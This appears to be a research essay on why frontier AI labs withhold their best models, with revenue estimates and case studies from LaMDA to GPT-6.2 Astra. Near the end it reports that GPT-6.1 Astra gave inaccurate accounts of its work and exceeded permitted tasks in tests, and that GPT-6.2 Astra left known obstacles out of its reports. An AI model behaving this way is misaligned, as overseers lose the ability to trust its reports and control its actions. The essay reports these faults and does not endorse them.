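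The lead widens faster when each new model is much more useful for research than the last. In the forecasting model mentioned earlier, the best system of February 2029 speeds up software research more than nine times as much as a system three months older. A leader with that advantage would gain more than eight months on its rival every month. A three-month lead would then be decisive, but at the 2026 rate it grows slowly.

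Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that even then, millions of virtual researchers might not speed up progress as much as their number suggests, because someone or something has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

### Selling just enough to stay ahead

Instead of withholding everything, a lab whose lead is growing can sell a model slightly better than its rival's best and keep its stronger models for internal use. Each time the rival matches the released model, the lab releases a somewhat better one.

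The table shows how this would work over a year if the rival sold each improvement as soon as it was ready. The leader starts three months ahead. Levels are measured in months of progress at the rival's pace, counted from the rival's level on the first day.

| Month | Rival's best model, just below what the leader sells | Leader's best internal model | Margin withheld | Margin withheld if both labs had the same pace |
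|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 3 |

The leader sells the best model on the market throughout. The rival's progress limits how large the withheld margin can be, but nothing in the table forces the leader to stop withholding. Even if both labs progress at the same pace, the leader could withhold three months of progress indefinitely. The withholding window still applies to each model, since the leader has to sell something as good once the rival does, but the leader can keep withholding newer models.

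Labs already do something similar. According to Interconnects, frontier labs keep some models internal and use them to generate training data for others. It attributes much of Claude Sonnet's success, when Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. A lab could repeat this indefinitely, selling each smaller model and withholding the larger one. Similarly, according to Epoch AI, Alibaba has published the weights of most of its models since 2024 but kept the best ones closed.

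The policy would also make the public gap misleading. Whenever the leader released a model only slightly better than the competition, a rival would match it soon afterwards. We would see short times to match whether the leading labs were level or one was far ahead and releasing no more than it needed to, so we can't tell from the seven-week and three-month figures which is the case.

Outsiders have few ways to tell what models a lab is using internally. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that released products do. California requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and no independent body checks them.

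To carry out the policy, the leader has to keep tested models ready to sell. If it started preparing one only after a rival's release, it could be behind for the two months or so that a release usually takes. It also has to guess what its rivals are about to do, and having a product on sale can help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company spotted MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

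### When a large lead removes the pressure to release

Buck and Anders think a lab would face less competitive pressure if it was confident it was solidly ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. They expect such a lab's internal models to diverge further from its products.

One argument is that withholding can reinforce a lab's lead. The lead lets the lab withhold its best models and use them to speed up its research, which extends the lead further. As the lead grows, the lab can respond to any rival by releasing an older model, so it gives up less and less by withholding its newest.

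Withholding can also slow the leader, because it needs revenue to pay for the chips its research uses. If using the model internally made research 1.5 times as productive but lost sales forced the lab to cut that research by a third, the lab would progress no faster than before. This is a serious problem for a lab that sells nothing new. A lab that always sells the best model on the market should lose much less, though it would give up whatever extra customers might have paid for the model it kept.

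The leader would also learn less from its users. Other labs' efforts to get records of real use suggest that such records are valuable. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers, and it suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its own model partly to gather conversations for distillation. A leader that sold a weaker model would still collect such records, but they would show where that model fails, and the withheld model may fail elsewhere.

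Rivals also use AI in their research, which is a better reason to doubt that the leader would keep pulling further ahead. If they follow the same path a few months later, the leader's advantage stays modest until each new model becomes dramatically more useful than the last. Rivals that can rent a strong model from another lab may not need to build their own to use in research.

The leader also has to know that it is solidly ahead, but labs can't see each other's unreleased models. Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Progress also comes in jumps. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, it scored 6.6 ECI points above the previous record, equal to nearly six months of progress at the 2026 rate. A leader whose unreleased model was only three months ahead of that record could not have matched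 o1-mini.

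## What a leader loses when a rival sells first

A leader that misjudges its rivals may end up selling the second-best model for a while. Whether it should release earlier to avoid this depends on how much it would lose by being second.

### The cost per week

A rough estimate multiplies a lab's yearly revenue by the share of sales that moves to the rival, then divides by 52:

loss per week = yearly revenue × share of sales that moves / 52

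Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If a rival won 5% of those sales, Anthropic would lose $62.5 million a week, using a rounded figure of $65 billion a year.

The leader starts losing customers to the rival's model when that model goes on sale, which is month five in the five-month baseline. From month two, though, it is already forgoing whatever people would have paid extra for its own better model. The leader keeps losing sales to the rival until it responds. A lab with a tested model ready can release it the same day, while one that needs two more months of preparation will lose sales for eight or nine weeks.

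The share of sales that moves to the rival is much harder to estimate, partly because many customers never buy the best model. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Claude Fable 5 accounted for 11% of spending on Anthropic's models a month after launch. Tunguz also finds that 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many labs' models, went to models scoring at least 10% below the week's best. That figure excludes the labs' direct sales and measures text rather than spending.

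11% is a reasonable guess at the most Anthropic could have lost quickly if it had withheld Fable 5 and a rival had sold an equally good model. But a customer that left for a better model might take the rest of its work too, and five customers brought in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

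| Share of sales that moves | Loss per week | Loss over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 million | $200 million |
| 5% | $62.5 million | $500 million |
| 11% (Fable 5's share of spending) | $137.5 million | $1.1 billion |
| 25% (the five largest customers) | $312.5 million | $2.5 billion |

Anthropic could afford the smaller losses. Muppidi and Hirsch report that it earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year, or nearly $40 million a week.

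A slow response gets expensive if customers keep leaving. If another 1% of sales moves to the rival every week, the leader loses $12.5 million in the first week and $25 million in the second. Its total loss reaches $450 million after eight weeks and $4.4 billion after six months.

### What happened when the lead changed hands

Sales have not followed the top benchmark score closely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion between March and July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), even though every model that set an ECI record in those months came from OpenAI or Google. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built its models into their own software and could switch models fairly easily. Anthropic was growing from a small base, though, and might have grown faster with the top model.

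Google passed OpenAI on ECI score in November 2025. Axios reports that Google then took consumer market share from OpenAI, and that OpenAI missed its own targets for revenue and users. Missing those targets doesn't mean that its sales fell. OpenAI regained the highest score after 23 days, so its commercial trouble seems to have lasted longer than its time in second place. But other factors may have contributed to that trouble, since Google had far more cash to spend and Anthropic was winning business customers in the same period.

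OpenAI held the top ECI score from December to June, but Anthropic overtook it in business revenue. Axios attributes this to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had aimed for $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and reached that target eight months early. OpenAI's Codex then quickly closed the gap.

The closest thing to a measured loss is Anthropic's weak third quarter. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Since revenue grew 145% between the first and second quarters, it must have been about $4.7 billion in the first and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter but only $5.2 billion in the third. Another rise of $6.9 billion would have brought third-quarter revenue to about $18.5 billion, so the shortfall was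 roughly 9% of that, or $1.6 billion ($125 million a week).

Rivals probably did not take all of that 9%. Fable 5 had the highest ECI score for at least the first two months of the quarter, and GPT-6 Astra came out only in the third. Zvi says people disliked three Claude Opus models in a row, which would have hurt sales whatever competitors did. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, which reduced revenue from every customer who would have bought it anyway. The shortfall would be far larger if measured against continued growth of 145% a quarter, but no company grows that fast for long.

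Zvi expects a strong fourth quarter because he thinks Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is clearly the best model available. If he is right, customers come back about as quickly as they leave, and a lab loses little by briefly falling to second place.

### Growth, fundraising and data

The formula treats revenue as fixed, but these companies plan to grow very fast. A lab that starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and grows by 20% a quarter takes in $108 billion over the next year. If being overtaken slows its growth to 15% a quarter, it takes in $96 billion. The slowdown costs almost $12 billion, while losing 5% of sales throughout the year would cost $5.4 billion.

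Slower growth is dangerous for a lab that has already ordered its chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that slower growth could make a default more likely. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

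Slower growth can also lower a company's valuation. Before Anthropic went public, shareholders had suggested a valuation of $2 trillion, and TechCentral.ie reports that the slower third quarter brought expectations down to about $1.5 trillion. In November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That price implies a value of about $1.5 trillion if we count shares that employees could still receive, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* does. At a $2 trillion valuation on the same basis, the price would have been about $111 a share, and Anthropic would have raised $22 billion more from the 801 million new shares it sold. Losing $62.5 million a week would take nearly seven years to add up to that much.

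The $22 billion is a high estimate of the damage. The earlier valuation may have been too optimistic, and Milwaukee Sun mentions several shocks to the industry that autumn, along with worries about rising interest rates. Anthropic still sold its shares above the price range it had announced, so a bad quarter made raising money more expensive but did not prevent it. OpenAI's position looked more precarious in the spring. Axios cites a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster.

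An overtaken lab also collects fewer records of how people use its models. If it loses 5% of its customers evenly across all kinds of work, it can probably still find most of its models' faults. It learns less if those who leave set the hardest tasks, and these customers have the most reason to want a better model.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its filings that differences between advanced models "may narrow", TechCentral.ie reports. *Anthropic Has No Moat* (Lasn, 2026) says the company's stated strategy is to stand out largely through how capable its models are. That strategy gives it a strong reason to sell its best model.

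The filings also describe reasons to hold back. Anthropic warns that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits, according to TechCentral.ie. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Delaying training sets a lab back more than withholding a finished model, because the lab can't use the model internally while it waits.

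Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That gives its directors some freedom to give up sales. But Zvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also says the company expects to lose to its rivals if its models don't help improve their successors. For a company that believes this, a new model may be most valuable when used internally.

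### What makes being overtaken cheaper

Long contracts would protect a leader, but many of Anthropic's customers don't have them. Executives told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments so they can switch as the market changes. Anthropic also makes nearly half its sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models, so a customer can often change models without changing supplier.

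Even without a contract, switching models can be a lot of work. Lasn, a developer, argues that a customer can do it in an afternoon, but events in the summer of 2026 suggest that this is true only for customers who have prepared. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from using its top models, and it switched the models off for everyone because it had no other way to comply in time. Jan Karstens, a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), says teams that had planned for a model to disappear barely noticed, while others had to scramble. In a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service. A company that dependent is unlikely to leave over a rival's slightly better model, though it may arrange a second supplier in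 case of another shutdown.

A shortage of computing power also reduces the loss. Suppose customers want to buy $70 billion of a lab's services a year, but the lab has only enough chips to supply $65 billion. If $3.25 billion of demand moves to a rival, the lab can sell the freed capacity to customers it had been turning away, and its revenue stays the same. The lab could also use spare chips for research. Anthropic lists a shortage of computing power among its main risks, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. But its September price cut is a sign that Anthropic was not turning many customers away by then, unless Opus had become much cheaper to run.

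A lab that sells its best model to selected partners keeps some of the revenue it would lose by withholding the model entirely. Observer reports that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone and offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research. A lab could go further and offer its best model only to its biggest buyers. For Anthropic, five contracts would cover a quarter of its revenue. Smaller customers could still leave, and a partner could lose interest once a rival sold an equally good model to everyone.

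### Selling products instead of the model

A lab can also earn money from a model by selling products built on it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a long lead should sell access to its model at a high price, but a lab with a narrow lead should keep its best model and use it to build software that competitors can't yet match. The article's reasoning is that when several labs are level, access becomes cheap and most of the profit goes to whoever has the best products.

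Anthropic and OpenAI already sell products such as Claude Code and Codex. If they withheld their best models, other software companies could no longer buy the models behind these products. A company that makes design software, for example, would have to use an older model to compete with Claude Design.

The immediate cost could be very high. Big Technology accepts that the strategy would probably "demolish" labs' revenue from selling direct access to their models. Those sales made up most of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2025. If they still made up half, losing them all would cost the lab $625 million a week, ten times the loss in the 5% example. The losses would also start on the first day instead of when a rival caught up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

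The strategy also assumes that a product can stay ahead after the model behind it has lost its lead. Lasn doubts this because all of Anthropic's products run on the same few models, and he thinks customers are paying for the models. Claude Code succeeded while OpenAI had the higher general score, which is evidence against his view. But Codex caught up within months, so a product may not hold its lead much longer than a model does. A rival could also sell its own model to every software company the leader had shut out.

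### Whether revenue can grow without better public models

The commenter on *Model access for third-parties* who doubted that labs could keep growing this way thought it would be a while before they could make money from models other than by selling access. Another commenter thought this was not far off. The author suggested finding new customers for existing models and giving investors private demonstrations, and pointed out that most of the largest technology companies have several businesses, as Google does beyond search. Private demonstrations would be harder for a listed company, since US rules restrict sharing information with only some investors. Another suggestion in the comments was to show progress using independent forecasts like METR's.

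Anthropic's customer numbers partly support the author. According to The Indian Express, customers who were buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Even in its bad quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to more than quadruple in a year. But Anthropic released new models throughout this period, so nobody knows how much of the growth it would have had without them.

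Falling prices are the best argument for the sceptical commenter. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, halving about every four months. A lab that kept selling the same model at the market price would need its customers to double their usage every four months to keep its revenue steady. Usage has grown that fast for the industry as a whole, and a Morningstar analyst expects total spending to hold up even after a 90% price cut. But a lab with an ageing model could easily do worse, because customers can get more for the same money elsewhere.

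A lab can avoid this without selling its largest model by distilling it into smaller, cheaper ones, as long as those keep up with what rivals sell. The sceptic's objection therefore applies mainly to a lab that stops improving its products, or whose smaller models fall behind those its rivals sell.

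## What happened when labs held models back

Several labs have withheld models that outsiders knew about, and their rivals' later progress provides a rough check on the five-month baseline. The baseline starts when a model becomes usable inside the lab, but for most of these models the earliest known date is the public announcement. Counting from the announcement makes the window look shorter than it was.

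### Google's LaMDA and the first Claude

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, on 18 May 2021. From August 2022 it let small groups of people try limited demonstrations, but it had no public chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 561 days after the LaMDA announcement. That December, Google's managers told staff that the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, because people trust Google for facts. Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

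LaMDA's window lasted more than 18 months, about as long as GPT-4's and over three times the baseline. But nobody ran LaMDA and ChatGPT on the same tests, so "comparable" here means only that both were general chatbots. Reviewers mostly found Bard worse than ChatGPT, and Google moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May. LaMDA may never have been as good as ChatGPT, or Google may have had less practice at making a chatbot people liked because it had kept its own from the public.

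In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it. This fits the employee's claim about May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so the baseline would have been roughly a month too short. Anthropic put Claude on sale on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's release.

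In the same statement, Anthropic said it changed its mind because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is unusually direct evidence that rivals' products affected a lab's decision to stop withholding a model. Anthropic didn't mention losing customers. It had been reluctant to show what such a model could do because it feared speeding up AI progress, and this concern mattered less once other companies had shown similar abilities.

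A rival's release can prompt the leader to stop withholding its model, either by threatening the leader's sales or by removing a safety reason for waiting. In both cases the leader releases soon after the rival, so the two look the same from the release dates alone.

### The olympiad model of 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The two labs were nearly even internally, but customers could not buy either model.

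On 1 August Google began selling a faster version of Deep Think, which reached only bronze-medal level in Google's own tests. It gave the gold-level version to a group of mathematicians. The first gold-level model that anyone could use was DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published on 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems.

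The window was therefore 4.3 months plus however long OpenAI had the model before announcing it. If OpenAI finished the model shortly before the contest, the five-month baseline was about right.

The comparison rests on six problems. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, former medallists marked OpenAI's, and DeepSeek reported its own result, on problems that had been public for four months. DeepSeek built its model specifically to write and check proofs, while OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. A customer who wanted a general assistant that could reason this well probably had to wait longer than 131 days.

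It isn't clear which of OpenAI's later products, if any, contain the olympiad model, so this case has no reliable release date. It can show how fast rivals caught up, but not whether they made OpenAI release anything.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case because Anthropic published when its staff began using the model. They started on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Before giving staff wide access to an early version, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before. News of the model leaked on 26 March, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to partners.

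Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that the public initially could not use at all. LaMDA and the first Claude are counterexamples, but Mythos Preview was unusual in that Anthropic published a full account of a model it was not selling.

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. In the company's tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said this ability would help defenders but could also help attackers if everyone had access. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic could therefore reverse the decision whenever it thought the risk was low enough.

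Anthropic still used the model itself. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes the system card, in which the company says it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human involvement than it gave earlier models.

Access outside the company grew steadily. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the total had reached roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, therefore had access to the model while the public did not, although the terms limited partners to cybersecurity work.

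The partners can't have replaced much ordinary revenue, because Anthropic gave them and other participants only up to $100 million in free usage, less than 1% of what it earned from all customers in the second quarter. Its revenue still grew by 145% that quarter, although no Mythos-class model was on general sale for 69 of the 91 days. Customers were buying Claude Opus models instead. Withholding its best model for two months clearly didn't stop Anthropic's growth, though it might have grown even faster with Mythos Preview on sale.

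#### When a rival caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. AISI made the most direct comparison by testing both models on its simulated company network. Each completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. A version of Mythos Preview saved after further training did so in 6 of 10.

Ten runs per model are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If two equally good models complete nine of 20 runs between them, one will beat the other by at least three runs about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may be better than GPT-5.5, or it may have been lucky. The models that tied at three runs each could also differ in ability.

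Mythos Preview has no general ECI score, so the closest evidence of its general ability comes from its successor, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Fable 5 scored only 0.77 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview was slightly weaker than Fable 5, OpenAI had roughly matched it by 23 April.

In programming, however, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 25 percentage points on Mercor's software engineering tasks. It also immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Behold Mythos!*. If Mythos Preview was nearly as good a programmer as Fable 5, customers may have had no equal from another lab until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 191 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had the best results of any model in software engineering,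 as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

The baseline would have predicted a comparable rival product around 24 July. Rivals caught up in cybersecurity and general ability three months before that date, sooner than even the low estimate of 2.5 months, but took about six weeks past it to catch up in programming. Since Anthropic withheld the model because of its cyber skills, the cyber result matters most for judging how long its decision kept such a model off the market. But Anthropic earns much of its money from programmers, and it may have had a lead in that market that it never used.

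A rival with an equally capable model also doesn't always give every customer full access to it. OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So an ordinary GPT-5.5 customer could not necessarily use it for everything Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

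#### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and 47 days after GPT-5.5, but a US government order soon suspended access to it (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*). Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave its partners as an upgrade to the preview.

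In April, before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic said it was developing models for general sale and the safeguards to go with them. Axios also reports that the company had made wider access depend on those safeguards. By June it had built them. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On this account, Anthropic was waiting for a way to sell the model without its most dangerous skills, rather than reacting to GPT-5.5.

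Anthropic may also have waited because Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Once partners had used up their free credits, they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Two months later, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, a 60% cut that would make sense if Anthropic had found a cheaper way to serve the model. But Anthropic didn't give cost as a reason for waiting, and it may have just chosen a higher price for the preview.

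Anthropic seems to have been in a hurry. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, though on average they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Without any pressure, Anthropic could have held the model back until it had reduced these errors, but it chose to sell a slightly worse product sooner. The launch page doesn't give a reason for the hurry. Competition is one possible reason, but Anthropic also needed revenue to pay for computing, and it may have wanted customers to benefit from the model sooner.

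### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In August 2026 it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities but said it would eventually release the model, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After more safety testing, OpenAI launched the model on 3 September for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

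According to The Next Web, the Financial Times described this launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead. That may be right, but Anthropic had been selling the highest-scoring model since June, and OpenAI still slowed down in August. The pressure to catch up did not stop OpenAI from delaying the model by a few weeks for testing.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

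Jain also said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Staff could therefore keep using a model the company won't sell.

#### When a rival caught up

GPT-6.1 Astra has no public score, so we can only assume that it was at least as good as GPT-6 Astra and no better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the line. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.2 was on sale by 11 November. On these assumptions, a rival had roughly matched GPT-6.1 Astra within 44 days of OpenAI shelving it.

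The true figure could be much lower. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only a small improvement on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 may have equalled it in September, before OpenAI cancelled the release. The true figure could also be higher, because OpenAI might have given up some capability to make GPT-6.2 Astra better behaved.

The baseline can be tested using the planned release date, without knowing when OpenAI finished the model. The model was due in October, so under the baseline a rival should have matched it about three months later, in January 2027. Fable 5.2 arrived at least seven weeks before that, so the baseline was too long in this case, unless GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger advance than its successor.

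#### Whether Fable 5.2 brought the successor forward

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and about a week after Fable 5.2 came out. A week is too short to train and test a new model, but long enough to bring forward a launch. OpenAI may not have done this, though, since its spokesperson said on the day it shelved Astra that it would release more models soon.

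The cancellation delayed customers by less than the full 50 days. They had expected a better Astra in October and got one on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks late. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, so the older Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI chose which test to publish, but a company with a product this competitive can cancel an update without much harm.

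GPT-6.2 Astra still had one of the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Most of its alignment results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain had named in GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been clearly better than the cancelled model but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept this fault as competitors improved. Only a comparison of all three models on the same tests could show which explanation is right.

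### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited it to organisations in its Fairwind programme, which gives vetted partners access for cybersecurity work. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google gave no date for a public release. But Google did publish prices, and it said that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access first. The published prices suggest that Google did not intend to keep the model to itself for long.

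Google made paying customers wait 13 days for Argon. It opened the model to them on 13 October, according to CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google waited because it was still testing the model.

Google's Argon had no withholding window to measure, because a rival was already selling an equally capable model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days before Google announced Argon. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The five-month baseline doesn't apply to Argon, because that baseline is for a leader and Google was catching up. A lab that announces a new model for partners only can seem to be withholding something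 exceptional when customers can already buy something as good.

Google had commercial reasons to release quickly. It had dropped its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* presents Argon as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. The introductory price, half of what Google planned to charge from December, fits that interpretation. Google says that its own teams using Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. It still released the model despite this internal benefit, which makes sense because it could sell Argon and keep using it.

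About two weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, again giving selected cybersecurity experts access first. This time Google had a slight lead. Carbon scored 59 on an index that combines nine tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Opus 5.5 had been on sale since September, and a one-point lead over it is too small to keep Google ahead for long. Within about two more weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set a new record on the ECI.

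Google later made Carbon widely available too, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Google told customers that Argon was still the better choice for most ordinary tasks, including most software engineering. If so, customers who could not yet get Carbon were missing little.

Anthropic presented partner-only access in April as an exceptional step for an exceptional model. By the autumn, OpenAI and Google were both using it as a routine launch stage that lasted days or weeks. These short periods are better understood as part of a lab's release lag than as an attempt to stay ahead by withholding the model.

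### Whether rivals caused the releases

Every lab in these cases that sold the withheld model or a successor did so after a rival had sold something comparable. This is weaker evidence that rivals force releases than it seems, because it would often happen by chance. Between GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Gemini 4 Neon around 18 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI launched at least a dozen major models, or about one every 19 days. A lab that picked its release date at random would usually release within a few weeks after a rival's launch.

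The evidence is better for a case in which the lab wasn't withholding anything. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Insiders described an urgent push to speed up the work in response to Google, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, and Altman temporarily paused other projects so that more people could work on GPT-5.2. He later said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal measures less than he had feared. This shows that a rival's launch can speed up the release of a model that a lab already plans to sell, perhaps by weeks. No similar account has emerged for Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

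Google's response to ChatGPT is the most convincing case of a rival ending a period of withholding. Google had waited over a year with no sign of a release date, then launched a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The first Claude is the next most convincing case, because Anthropic itself linked the release to its shrinking lead over rivals, though for a reason other than sales. The completion of safeguards explains the release of Mythos Preview at least as well as competition from GPT-5.5 does. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that competition doesn't always lead to a release, since OpenAI cancelled its launch while Anthropic was selling a model about as good.

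All of these labs gave safety, testing or the experimental nature of the model as their reason for waiting. None said it was keeping a model to gain an advantage in research, and a lab with that motive would have little reason to announce the model. The cases are therefore a better guide to how fast rivals catch up than to how long a lab would withhold a model it wanted for itself. They also show little about long waits, because in the 2026 cases each lab was selling the model or its successor within about two months of announcing or shelving the original.

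### The cases side by side

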